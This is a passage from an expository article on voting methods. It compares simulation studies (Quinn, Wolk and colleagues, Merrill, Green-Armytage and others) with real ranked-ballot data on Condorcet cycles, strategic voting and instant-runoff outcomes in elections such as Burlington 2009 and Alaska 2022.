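Smith also calculated satisfaction from stances on issues, giving each voter and candidate a number between −1 and 1 for each issue. The program multiplies the voter's stance by the candidate's on each issue, adds up the products, and adds some random variation. Unlike in the usual spatial model, which is based on distance, voters get more satisfaction from candidates who lean strongly in their direction. On a single issue, a voter at 0.1 prefers a candidate at 1 to a candidate at 0.1, because 0.1 × 1 is more than 0.1 ×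 0.1. In the spatial model, the same voter prefers the candidate at 0.1, who agrees with them exactly.

Most distance-based models draw everyone's position on each issue from a bell curve. Quinn's version used many issues, each less important than the last. The weakness of these models is that the electorate is symmetrical around its center, so the candidate nearer the center wins any head-to-head contest and there is almost always a Condorcet winner. Quinn thought this made elections too easy and that independent random utilities made them too hard.

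He therefore built a model with clusters to imitate how people form political camps. It groups issues into unlabeled sets, which can be thought of as social, economic and foreign policy. It sorts voters into camps independently for each set, so two people can agree about the economy and disagree about foreign policy. Each camp has its own average position, spread of opinion and level of concern about the issues.

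The program forms camps by adding voters one at a time. Each new voter either joins an existing camp, with a probability proportional to the camp's size, or starts a new one. In the standard settings that Wolk and colleagues later used, the second voter has a 1 in 2 chance of starting a new camp, and the 101st has a 1 in 101 chance. With these settings, 101 voters form about five camps, on average, for each set of issues. Other settings produce a few dominant camps or many small ones.

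This is more lifelike than a single bell curve, but the researcher has to choose more numbers. Quinn picked values that seemed to him to produce realistic electorates, then varied them to see whether the results held up. About 2% of the elections in the version he used had a Condorcet cycle, which is less than with random utilities but well above the two in 538 found in American ranked-choice elections.

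### Quinn's 2017 results

Quinn published his simulations in 2017. According to Equal Vote, he was then finishing a doctorate in statistics at Harvard and was vice chair of the Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting. He tested electorates of honest voters, strategic voters, and mixtures of the two. He also tested one-sided strategy, in which only the runner-up's supporters vote strategically. For most methods, a strategic voter gives one of the two frontrunners as much support as the ballot allows and the other as little as possible.

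| Method | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked Pairs | 98% | 86% |
| STAR | 98% | 91% |
| Score voting | 96% | 84% |
| 3-2-1 voting | 95% | 92% |
| Approval voting | 95% | 89% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 92% | 79% |

Plurality scored around 75%. Ranked Pairs is a Condorcet method that accepts the pairwise majorities one by one, starting with the largest, and skips any that would complete a cycle. In 3-2-1 voting, voters rate each candidate good, acceptable or bad. The three candidates with the most "good" ratings become semifinalists, the two semifinalists with the fewest "bad" ratings become finalists, and the finalist rated higher on more ballots wins. Quinn thought 3-2-1 voting was the best choice for large political elections because strategic voting barely affected it and its ballot was simple. The range for approval voting covers most, but not all, levels of strategy.

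Majority judgment resisted strategic voting better than 3-2-1 voting but never scored above 92%. The Borda count could score below 0% when voters were strategic, because supporters of each frontrunner rank the other frontrunner last, below candidates they think have no chance, and one of those candidates can collect enough points to win.

Critics of approval voting worry that many voters will approve only their favorite, which would make the method much like plurality. Quinn found that when up to 70% of voters did so, the results improved slightly. In his model, approval voting can work well even if only a minority of voters approve more than one candidate.

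Quinn also sorted the elections by type. In almost half, the Condorcet winner also had the most first choices, so any reasonable method should do well. About 9% were center squeezes, like the 100-voter election. Most methods handle these tolerably, but instant-runoff voting has trouble with them. Another 9% had a spoiler that caused problems under plurality but that most other methods could handle.

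The overall score is in effect an average across these types, weighted by how common each one is, and a different preference model would mainly change those weights. If center squeezes occur in fewer than 9% of real elections, instant-runoff voting should score above 92% with honest voters, assuming the rest of the model holds.

Quinn's program models strategy more crudely. It sets in advance who will vote strategically, while real voters may respond to what they expect their opponents to do. Quinn doubted, for example, that strategic voting by only one side would last, because the frontrunner's supporters would probably retaliate.

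Quinn listed several things that the score can't measure, however realistic the simulated voters are. The score covers only who wins from a given list of candidates, but a voting method may also affect who runs and how they campaign, and some methods are harder for voters to understand or for officials to count. He used the word "satisfaction" partly because voters' feelings about a result can differ from how much good the winner does them in office, so a candidate whom voters like but who governs badly still gets a high score.

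### The 2023 study

Wolk, Quinn and Marcus Ogren refined this work in the paper introduced in the first section. They kept a clustered spatial model but replaced Quinn's treatment of strategy with voters who respond to the simulated poll. Their main comparison used 10,000 electorates, each with six candidates and 5,001 voters. They used 101 voters for the experiments on strategy, after checking that the smaller number made little difference.

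STAR and Smith/minimax had the highest voter satisfaction efficiency of the methods tested. Approval voting also did well when voters behaved in the way that suited it best. Whenever taking the poll into account benefited the voter under a given method, it also raised that method's score, as it did for plurality in the 100-voter example. Under instant-runoff voting and Smith/minimax, voters who used the poll got worse results for themselves than honest voters did.

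The results stayed broadly similar when Wolk and colleagues changed the settings. They tried random utilities and bell curves in two and three dimensions, and elections with 3, 9 and 12 candidates. They also tried perfectly accurate polls, and polls in which almost every voter approved only one candidate. These checks make it unlikely that one arbitrary setting produced the ranking. They give less assurance about the rules that the simulated voters follow, because the same team wrote those rules for every run.

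That matters because the team has an interest in the outcome. The paper discloses Wolk's post at the Equal Vote Coalition, which promotes STAR. Equal Vote reports that Quinn joined its board in 2020, which the paper doesn't mention. But Quinn's early work on the model came before serious campaigning for STAR and helped prompt it, and he had hoped it would support methods like majority judgment. The team also published its code, so other researchers can substitute their own assumptions.

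### How much strategic voting pays

A voting method might score well when voters are honest and still give them strong reasons to vote dishonestly. Wolk and colleagues measured this incentive with Pivotal Voter Strategic Incentive. The program picks a group of voters and a strategy, then changes the group's ballots one at a time, starting with the voter who has the most to gain, until the winner changes. It records how much better or worse the new winner is for the voter whose ballot changed the result, and divides this by how much more that voter likes their favorite than an average candidate. It then averages the results over all the elections, counting an election as zero if the strategy doesn't change the winner.

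In the 100-voter election, instant-runoff voting elects C, but the winner changes to B once eight supporters of A rank B first. With the original utilities, the eighth voter gains 6 points. The election contributes this gain divided by the difference between the voter's favorite (10) and an average candidate (5.3), or about 130%, to the average. If B were worth only 1 to the voter, the contribution would be about 16%. An average of 3% could therefore come from one election like the first in every 43, with no effect in the others.

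| Method | Most rewarding strategy tested | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Abandon the favorite for a stronger candidate | 14% |
| Approval voting | Draw the line between the two most popular candidates | 10% |
| Approval voting with a top-two runoff | The same | 3% |
| Instant-runoff voting | Rank a stronger candidate above the favorite | 3% |
| STAR | Exaggerate scores upward without changing their order | 2% |
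| Smith/minimax | None | Below zero |

The strategy that produces approval voting's strategic incentive figure is sincere in the sense used earlier. The figure therefore measures a different kind of behavior than plurality's figure does, although in both cases voters gain by following the polls.

Wolk and colleagues also found that voters under approval voting had a 9.8% incentive to withdraw support from their favorite, but left this figure off their charts in case readers misunderstood it. Approval voting never makes it necessary to withdraw that support. The measure compares this strategy with a ballot that already takes the poll into account but may still approve both frontrunners or neither, so a voter gains by approving only the better of the two. Dropping a favorite who has little chance of winning as well does almost no harm, but it doesn't help either.

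Smith/minimax's result is impressive, but it applies only to the simulated strategies. When voters under Smith/minimax consider the poll, they rank all the candidates by the same products that plurality voters use to choose one. This can push a disliked frontrunner below candidates the voter likes even less, and can also lower the voter's favorite. Such a crude strategy hurts the voters who use it more than it helps them. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that some voters could still gain by misstating their rankings in some elections, and a voter who did so only when the polls clearly showed an opportunity might benefit overall.

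## How simulated rankings change with the assumptions

Wolk and colleagues checked their results by changing the settings of one program. Comparing different teams' programs is a harder test, because each team chooses how to model voters and candidates and how to measure results. When voters are honest, the Borda count and Condorcet methods do well in most simulations run since the 1970s, and plurality usually comes last or close to last among the well-known methods. Instant-runoff voting's rank varies the most, from almost level with Condorcet methods in some studies to near the bottom with plurality in others.

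### Random voters and spatial voters

Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, tested seven methods on two kinds of preference model. One used random utilities, and the other drew the positions of voters and candidates from bell curves. He measured how often each method elected the Condorcet winner, and how much total utility the winner provided, using the formula now called voter satisfaction efficiency. The Borda count, Black's procedure and Coombs's rule (like instant-runoff voting, but eliminating the candidate with the most last places) did well on both measures. Plurality did badly, and approval voting, the two-round runoff and instant-runoff voting were generally in between.

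Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reproduces scores from Merrill's 1988 book for elections with five candidates and 1,000 voters. The spatial columns have two issues, and voters' positions on the two are correlated.

| Method | Random utilities | Spatial, candidates as spread out as voters | Spatial, candidates half as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 95% | 98% | 97% |
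| Black's procedure | 93% | 97% | 96% |
| Approval voting | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| Coombs's rule | 87% | 96% | 92% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 82% | 88% | 40% |
| Two-round runoff | 81% | 86% | 28% |
| Plurality | 70% | 64% | −1% |

Switching from random utilities to a spatial model barely changes how the methods rank. Moving the candidates closer to the center makes plurality no better than a random draw and cuts the score of instant-runoff voting by more than half. The cause is again center squeeze. The outermost candidates are nearest to all the voters farther out, so the candidates in the middle get few first choices. In a 1978 simulation with four bunched candidates, John Chamberlin and Michael Cohen found that plurality elected the candidate farthest from the center 38% of the time and the one closest to it 23% of the time. Instant-runoff voting elected the closest candidate 33% of the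 time, and a Condorcet method did so 87% of the time.

In Merrill's simulations with four unrelated issues, instant-runoff voting scored 82% even when the candidates were bunched together. With four issues and widely spread candidates, it scored 98%. Its scores within this one family of spatial models range from 40% to 98%.

It isn't obvious which of these settings is realistic, partly because the voting method may affect the positions candidates take. Merrill's results suggested that candidates who want to win under plurality, a runoff or instant-runoff voting would not all move to the median. If so, candidates are less likely to bunch tightly under the methods that perform worst when they do, and a simulation that gives every method the same candidates may underrate those methods.

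In *A statistical model for Condorcet efficiency based on simulation*, Merrill (1985) concluded that many methods would elect the Condorcet winner less often in a polarized society and more often if voters were unsure where candidates stood. Approval voting and Coombs's rule were the least sensitive to these changes.

Adding candidates also widens the gaps between voting methods. *Election Simulator 3000*, an open-source program, comes within about one percentage point of Weber's scores for random utilities. With 255 candidates, it gives plurality 13% and the Borda count 99.8%. The program also reproduces some of Merrill's results, which makes programming errors a less likely cause of disagreements between these studies.

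### Utilities from surveys

Other researchers take utilities from surveys in which people rate real politicians. *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures* (Merrill and Tideman, 1991) uses ratings from American presidential election surveys between 1972 and 1984. Average utility was almost the same for the winners under approval voting and a Condorcet method, but significantly lower for the winners under plurality.

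Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, used surveys on a larger scale. They compared 54 rules in elections with three candidates, which they generated in six ways:

- ratings of politicians in the Politbarometer, a long-running German survey, which gave 126,637 elections
- similar ratings from the American National Election Studies, which gave 847 elections
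- a spatial model with one issue
- a spatial model with eight issues
- impartial culture
- impartial anonymous culture, which makes every possible division of the voters among the six rankings equally likely

They calculated how often honest voting elects the candidate with the highest total utility, and how often no group of voters could get a result they all prefer by changing their ballots. The table shows some results from the German survey.

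| Method | Best candidate wins | No group can manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting, exact utilities | 100% | 18.1% |
| Score voting, stretched scores | 95.5% | 70.3% |
| Borda count | 95.4% | 62.3% |
| Approval voting | 95.4% | 71.9% |
| Minimax | 95.2% | 84.6% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Plurality | 90.3% | 77.5% |
| Drawing one ballot at random | 51.8% | 100% |

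Condorcet-Hare elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner otherwise. Score voting gets 100% in the first row because voters write their exact utilities on the ballot. Apart from that row, plurality and the random ballot, the methods in the table are within about one point of each other at finding the best candidate. The differences in the last column are much larger.

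The last column also helps explain why the figures in the middle column are so similar. Under instant-runoff voting, a majority that agrees on a candidate can always elect that candidate by ranking them first, so if no group can change the result, no majority prefers anyone else to the winner. The instant-runoff winner therefore lost no head-to-head contest in at least 98% of these elections. By contrast, in Merrill's elections with bunched candidates and two correlated issues, instant-runoff voting elected the Condorcet winner only 34% of the time.

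Green-Armytage and colleagues found similar efficiency scores with both surveys, with the eight-issue spatial model, and with impartial anonymous culture. The correlations between these four sets of scores were all at least 0.86. However, they cover all 54 rules, and the few that do very badly everywhere, such as the random ballot, raise them. We can therefore learn little from these correlations about the order of the good methods, whose scores are close together.

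The one-issue spatial model gave the most unusual efficiency scores, with every method that awards points by position, including the Borda count, doing worse than every Condorcet method. In the other five sets of elections, a positional method came first or tied for first among the ranked methods. Green-Armytage and colleagues considered the one-issue model unrealistic for elections between people, because only the two outermost candidates can be anyone's last choice in it.

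### A large gap in simulated Senate races

Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion in *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*. They simulated more than half a million US Senate elections for the research company Mathematica and compared eight voting rules. Condorcet methods consistently did much better than the others and differed very little from one another. Plurality and instant-runoff voting came last on every measure.

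One likely reason for the disagreement is that Zhang and colleagues varied the number of candidates, while Green-Armytage and colleagues always used three. With more candidates, instant-runoff voting has more rounds in which to eliminate a Condorcet winner. The source of the data doesn't explain the disagreement, because both groups used the American National Election Studies.

The simulations also differ in how they judge winners. Zhang and colleagues asked whether winners were centrist, representative and preferred by a majority, and whether spoilers could change the result. Some of these measures favor Condorcet methods almost by definition, since a Condorcet winner beats every rival, can't lose to a spoiler and, if preferences fit on one line, is the median voter's favorite. Total utility doesn't favor Condorcet winners in this way.

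The preference models probably matter as well. Green-Armytage and colleagues used ratings of real politicians, some more popular than others, and a generally popular politician tends to win under any method. Zhang and colleagues simulated political tribalism, polarization and different kinds of primary election, all of which can leave a broadly acceptable candidate with few first-choice votes. It is unclear how much each of these differences contributes.

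Zhang and colleagues also found that Copeland's method was the only one without spoilers in their simulated elections, but it isn't immune to them in general. In Condorcet's cycle, all three candidates tie under Copeland's method. If a tiebreaker then elects A, B is a spoiler, because C would beat A if B withdrew. The simulation left out strategic voting and strategic decisions by candidates.

### Ballots that leave candidates out

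Most simulations assume that voters rank every candidate. *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when voters leave some candidates unranked. It extends a study by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, who found that Condorcet methods elect much more moderate winners than instant-runoff voting.

McCune and colleagues used a national survey to place each state's voters on a left–right line of length 1. For each state and setting, they simulated 100,000 elections with three or four randomly chosen voters as the candidates. In Michigan, with four candidates, complete rankings and a polarized electorate, the instant-runoff winner was on average 0.189 from the median voter, compared with 0.134 for the Condorcet winner.

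Next, they let voters rank only the candidates close enough to their own position. They set the cutoff so that about a third of ballots would name just one candidate, as in real American ranked-choice elections. The difference between the two methods vanished in Michigan and nearly vanished in most other states, but not in those where opinion varied little, such as Hawaii.

The 100-voter election shows how this can happen. With complete ballots, B is the Condorcet winner and instant-runoff voting elects C. If the 40 voters who rank A>B>C list only A, C beats B by 35 to 25 and A by 60 to 40, so a Condorcet method also elects C. The result is the same if only 31 of the 40 leave B off their ballots. The voters' opinions have not changed, but the ballots no longer show that most of them prefer B to C.

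The gap closes mainly because Condorcet methods get worse. In Alaska's three-candidate elections, the Condorcet winner's average distance from the median voter rose from 0.118 to 0.151 when McCune and colleagues combined short ballots with abstention and uncertainty about the candidates' positions. Uncertainty alone had little effect.

The results depend on which voters leave candidates off their ballots. When McCune and colleagues shortened ballots at random, more of the gap remained. Zhang and colleagues simulated short ballots and still found a consistent advantage for Condorcet methods. McCune and colleagues knew of no thorough study of why real voters stop ranking, so it is hard to say which kind of short ballot is more realistic. They also note that a voter who strongly dislikes one candidate might rank everyone else to keep that candidate out.

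Simulating approval voting requires a similar assumption about how much voters must like a candidate to approve them. Green-Armytage and colleagues had voters approve every candidate they liked at least as much as the average one. Wolk and colleagues used a higher threshold. Quinn ran one version with an above-average rule and another in which 60% of voters approved only their favorite. He reported to the Center for Election Science that the above-average rule was not ideal in his model.

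The rule voters use to decide which candidates to approve can change the winner of a single election, as it did in the 100-voter example, but it seems to matter less over many elections. Merrill and Tideman tried several such rules, and approval voting still came out close to the Condorcet method.

### What strategic voters know

Estimates of strategic voting depend on who takes part and what they know. Green-Armytage and colleagues count an election as open to manipulation if a group of any size could gain by voting strategically. They assume that the group knows how everyone else will vote and that nobody else responds. By this standard, groups could manipulate minimax in 15% of the German elections and instant-runoff voting in only 2%. Wolk and colleagues, whose strategic voters followed simple rules based on an imprecise poll, found the opposite order.

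In the 100-voter election, C's 35 supporters might try to defeat B by ranking B last (C>A>B). A would then beat B by 75 to 25, B would beat C by 65 to 35, and C would beat A by 60 to 40. This is a cycle, and A's defeat is the narrowest, so minimax elects A, the candidate C's supporters like least. Condorcet-Hare elects C from the same ballots, so the strategy succeeds. Condorcet-Hare is therefore vulnerable to strategic voting in this election when minimax is not, although it is vulnerable in far fewer elections overall.

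Green-Armytage and colleagues recommend Condorcet-Hare because it combines efficiency with resistance to strategy. Darlington agrees that it resists strategy better than minimax in theory, but argues that the risks and practical difficulties of strategic voting would deter voters under either method. He therefore prefers minimax, which chose better winners in his own simulations. His argument depends on how people behave, which can't be determined by simulating possible strategies.

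### Counting wins or measuring losses

Simulations also differ in how they score a result. With the utilities from the previous section's first example, B's total in the 100-voter election is 700 and C's is 450. Suppose a method elects C. The election is a failure if the measure is how often the best candidate wins. Dividing the winner's total by the best candidate's gives 64%, and voter satisfaction efficiency is −36%.

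Condorcet methods look better when they are scored by how much utility voters lose rather than by how often the best candidate wins. In Merrill's simulations with two correlated issues and candidates as spread out as voters, the candidate with the highest total utility was the Condorcet winner in only 83% of the elections that had one. Yet Black's procedure scored 97% on utility, because the Condorcet winner was usually almost as good as the best candidate. The choice of measure mattered less in the simulations by Green-Armytage and colleagues, who found little difference from their main results when they calculated the winner's utility as a share of the best candidate's.

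Darlington deliberately chose a measure that magnifies differences. He simulated elections with ten candidates and, when comparing two methods, considered only elections in which they chose different winners. Suppose two methods disagree in 2% of elections and one chooses the better candidate in 80% of those. Darlington's measure would show that method leading 80 to 20, although it does better in only 1.6% of all elections and worse in 0.4%. His measure is useful for choosing between two methods that are equally easy to adopt, but it doesn't show whether the improvement justifies replacing one with the other.

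### Violations of Arrow's conditions

*Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (Pandit and Cutrone, 2023) uses simulations to estimate how often 13 methods violate Arrow's conditions under impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture. With four candidates and at least 30 voters, every method except pairwise majority violated at least one condition in more than 98% of elections. Pairwise majority violated at least one in 27% of elections with 10,000 voters under impartial culture.

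These failure rates are so high partly because impartial culture makes every head-to-head contest almost a tie, so a small disturbance can reverse the result. Under impartial anonymous culture, which allows more lopsided elections, Ranked Pairs violated independence in 76% of elections with three candidates and 10,000 voters, compared with 100% under impartial culture. With four candidates the difference nearly disappears, because half of the 24 possible rankings put A above B, and random shares of the voters tend to even out across that many rankings.

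The test for independence is also very strict. For each pair of candidates, Pandit and Cutrone generated 500 new profiles that kept the voters' preferences between those two and shuffled the rest at random. If the group's ordering of the pair changed in even one new profile, the original election counted as a violation, even if no losing candidate had changed the actual winner.

Pandit and Cutrone report that plurality violates independence in 100% of elections, even landslides. Suppose that 99% of voters prefer A to B and plurality ranks A above B. If every voter moved C to the top of the ballot, A and B would tie with no first choices, which violates independence. Pairwise majority counts as failing only if the original election lacks a consistent majority ranking. The comparison is therefore biased toward pairwise majority, which would also violate independence if it had a fallback for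 cycles.

### Comparing simulated voters with real ones

Some assumptions can be tested against real votes. Darlington describes a 2012 study of hundreds of real elections, in which Tideman and Florenz Plassmann found that spatial models fitted the votes far better than models in which candidates differ only in general quality. If everyone wants the same thing and voters make independent mistakes about quality, a voter who prefers B to A is, if anything, more likely than others to prefer B to C. Impartial culture also predicts a positive correlation between these two preferences, of 1/3. On a left–right line with B in the middle, the correlation is negative, because left-wing voters prefer A to B, right-wing voters prefer C to B, and few people rank B last.

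Tideman and Plassmann (2014), in *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the "best" candidate?*, used a spatial model that could produce votes with the same statistical structure as real ones. Of the 14 rules they compared, Black's procedure tended to choose the best candidate most often, especially with few voters. Plurality, anti-plurality and Bucklin voting did poorly, and did worst with many voters. Anti-plurality elects the candidate with the fewest last places. Bucklin voting adds second choices to first choices, then third choices, and so on until someone has a majority. Because the model matches real votes, these results are better evidence than those from impartial culture.

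The frequency of cycles is another check on the simulations. In a document for the Center for Election Science, Quinn says that his clustered model generally produces cycles for first place in about 5–15% of elections, depending on the settings and the number of candidates, and he calls that range realistic. The version he ran used one choice of settings and produced cycles in about 2% of elections, which is consistent with his description of the model but below the realistic range. Even 2% is more than the share observed in American ranked-choice elections, so Condorcet methods and instant-runoff voting may face somewhat more cycles in his simulations than they would in practice.

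Researchers can also test a simulation by checking whether voting methods disagree in it about as often as they do in real elections. *Election Simulation Survey* (2023) does this for several kinds of simulation, including spatial models and hybrids. If instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods disagree far more often in a simulation than on real ballots, the simulation will exaggerate the benefit of switching between them.

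Such checks are becoming easier. McCune and colleagues matched the share of short ballots to that in real elections, then added one feature at a time and found that short ballots had the largest effect. The simulation package VoteKit can generate ballots from several models, including one based on past city council elections in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

However, real ranked ballots can test only the rankings in a simulation. In the previous section's example, B could be the best or the worst candidate with the same 100 rankings, depending on how much voters liked their second choice. So a preference model could match every ranking in a real election and still give the wrong voter satisfaction efficiency.

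## What ballot records show

Election offices in the United States, Scotland and Australia have released enough ranked ballots for researchers to count how often real elections produce the failures that theorists have proved possible.

### Condorcet winners and cycles

*BallotRank* covers four large collections of ranked ballots. For the online polls, the two averages include only polls that had a Condorcet winner.

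| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Average candidates | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Australia, state and local | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 | 33 |

Under impartial culture, a quarter of large elections with five candidates would have no Condorcet winner. The share is far lower in the political elections but close to a quarter in the online polls.

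The polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a vote. A poll has no Condorcet winner if the leading options form a cycle or tie, and both are much more likely in a small group. If each voter has a 51% chance of preferring one option to another, that option will almost certainly win among 100,000 voters. Among 33 voters, its expected lead is less than one vote, while the lead typically varies by almost six votes through chance. If two options are equally popular, 32 voters will tie about 14% of the time, compared with 0.3% for 70,000 voters. Having more options also makes a Condorcet winner less likely, since a winner among nine has to beat each of the other eight. The polls are therefore a poor guide to elections in cities or states.

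Scottish wards fall in between. They have fewer voters than the American elections, and most of them elect several councillors, so a party often runs more than one candidate.

Both American cycles depended on very small margins. In the 2021 city council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had swapped the two, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If 24 voters who ranked Manigo above Hutchinson had swapped the two, there would have been no cycle.

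Most countries don't use ranked ballots, so researchers have to work out voters' rankings from surveys. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers turned these ratings into rankings. They found one cycle for first place, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, which disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups.

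Earlier evidence was much more limited. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed 47 studies covering 265 elections and concluded that the question was "still unsettled". Barbaro and Kurella know of two national elections that probably had a cycle, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a cycle in a poll that asked Danes whom they wanted as prime minister. So cycles do occur among large groups of voters, but the newer counts are strong evidence that they are rare in political elections.

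Cycles also seem to be rare outside politics. Members of the American Psychological Association rank the candidates for its offices, and the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and others have searched these elections for cycles. All 28 of the association's elections in *BallotRank* had a Condorcet winner. Hansen, in *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, built seven-candidate elections from Yahoo users' ratings of musicians and found that few lacked a Condorcet winner. Researchers who used Netflix users' film ratings also found little sign of cycles. Many people contributed ratings, but nothing depended on the results, so they are weaker evidence about politics.

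These counts mostly concern first place, but Arrow's social ordering condition requires a consistent ranking of all the candidates. McCune and McCune found cycles among the losing candidates in two 2021 New York City Council primaries, although both had a Condorcet winner. Barbaro and Kurella found four such cases in their 253 elections. These cycles matter only if someone needs a ranking of the losing candidates.

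### How often the method changes the winner

Researchers can also recount the same ballots under several methods. Olson's *RCV Election Data* contains 382 files of ranked ballots, with more than 15 million votes in total. In 20 of the files, about 5%, instant-runoff voting elected someone other than the candidate with the most first choices.

Instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods disagree even less often. McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, examined 331 American elections with at least three candidates and found only two single-seat elections in which instant-runoff voting failed to elect a Condorcet winner: Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* reports on about 4,000 elections, roughly half of them political, and the two kinds of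 method agreed in the overwhelming majority. The institute's researchers concluded that the choice makes little practical difference, and they lean towards instant-runoff voting because they consider it easier to implement.

These figures are far below those in the simulations. About 9% of Quinn's simulated elections were center squeezes. If the real rate is below 1%, his model underrates instant-runoff voting. But part of the difference may come from ballots that rank only some of the candidates. McCune and colleagues found in their simulations that such ballots can hide a center squeeze.

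Much of the agreement is automatic, because a candidate with a majority of first choices wins under all these methods. McCune and Wilson's full collection has 132 elections with exactly three candidates, and 68 of them had such a candidate. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) studied 521 single-seat elections and found that methods disagree more often as an election gets closer to a tie. The choice of voting method therefore matters less in a city that expects lopsided races than in one that expects close contests among three strong candidates.

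The Borda count disagrees with other methods more often, partly because it needs a rule for candidates whom a voter leaves unranked. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, report that McCune and McCune found the lowest agreement between any two methods, about 76%, between plurality and one version of the Borda count. Fox and Bruyns tested five versions on 421 American elections. Candidates with a majority of first choices rarely or never lost, depending on the version, although the possibility is a well-known objection to the Borda count. Unlike instant-runoff voting, none of the versions can make a candidate lose by gaining support. But voters could more often have benefited from leaving candidates off their ballots or ranking a compromise candidate first.

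### Burlington, 2009

Five candidates ran for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, in March 2009. Dan Smith and James Simpson, who had the fewest first choices, were eliminated together.

| Candidate | First choices | Second count | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurt Wright, Republican | 2,951 | 3,294 | 4,061 |
| Bob Kiss, Progressive | 2,585 | 2,981 | 4,313 |
| Andy Montroll, Democrat | 2,063 | 2,554 | |
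| Dan Smith, independent | 1,306 | | |
| James Simpson, Green | 35 | | |

Wright would have won under plurality, and Kiss won under instant-runoff voting. But when the ballots are used to compare the candidates in pairs, Montroll beat Kiss by about 590 votes and Wright by about 930. He was eliminated because he was third in the second count, 427 votes behind Kiss.

Wright was a spoiler, since Montroll would have beaten Kiss if Wright had not run. Montroll would also have won if 371 of Wright's supporters who preferred Montroll to Kiss had ranked Montroll first. The second count would then have been 2,981 for Kiss, 2,925 for Montroll and 2,923 for Wright, so Wright would have dropped out instead of Montroll. Instant-runoff voting still did better than plurality by the majority standard, because plurality would have elected Wright, who would have lost to either of the other two head to head.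 Burlington's voters repealed instant-runoff voting the following year.

### Alaska, August 2022

The Alaska election had only three candidates, so a small table can show all the rankings. The counts are from McCune and Wilson, and other published counts differ slightly.

| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | | 27,070 | 15,478 | 11,262 | 53,810 |
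| Palin | 34,078 | | 3,659 | 21,237 | 58,974 |
| Peltola | 47,419 | 4,647 | | 23,733 | 75,799 |

Begich was eliminated first and Palin was a spoiler (see the first section). On these counts Begich was the Condorcet winner, beating Peltola by 87,888 to 79,458 and Palin by 101,229 to 63,621. Fox and Bruyns find three more failures in the same election, and the table shows how many votes each would have required.

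- If 2,583 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had put Begich first, Palin would have dropped out and Begich would have won. These voters would have had their second choice elected instead of their last.
- If 5,165 of the same voters had stayed at home, Palin would have dropped out with 53,809 first choices, one fewer than Begich. Begich would then have beaten Peltola by 82,723 to 79,458. By voting, they helped to elect the candidate they liked least.
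- If between 5,165 and 8,429 voters who listed only Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Peltola would have lost. Palin would have dropped out, and Peltola's extra votes would not have been enough to beat Begich.

Theorists disagree about how much the last two matter. Fox and Bruyns quote an earlier paper by Graham-Squire and McCune, who doubt that voters would ever try to produce such a result. Fox and Bruyns reply that it can happen by accident, because debates, advertisements and scandals move thousands of votes in the last days of a campaign. If 6,000 people had switched from ranking Peltola first and Palin second to listing only Palin, Peltola would have won because she lost their support. The final ballots would not show whether this had happened. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to few elections.

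A much more common complaint concerns the 11,262 voters who ranked only Begich. Their ballots did not count in the final round, so Peltola won with 48.4% of all the ballots in the table. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, studied 182 elections for political office and rarely observed most of the method's known faults. However, winners often lacked a majority of all the ballots cast because many voters had ranked only candidates who were eliminated. This is a fault only if voters who ranked none of the finalists should be included when calculating a majority.

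### Weak winners and divided electorates

McCune and Wilson's 2026 paper on how often instant-runoff voting elects the weakest of three candidates also examined ballots from 401 real American elections, each reduced to its last three candidates. On the original ballots, the winner had the lowest Borda score in at most one election and came last under Bucklin voting in two. When McCune and Wilson filled in the short ballots in the proportions other voters had chosen, the winner came last under Bucklin voting in nine elections and had the most last-place rankings in 11, less than 3% of the total. Many earlier studies found far fewer faults in real elections than in simulations, but this paper found similar rates in both when some ballots were short.

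One of the weak winners was Worlobah in Minneapolis, but whether she has the lowest Borda score depends on how the count treats unranked candidates. Worlobah scores lowest if they get no points, Gordon if they share the leftover points, and Arab if each gets a full point.

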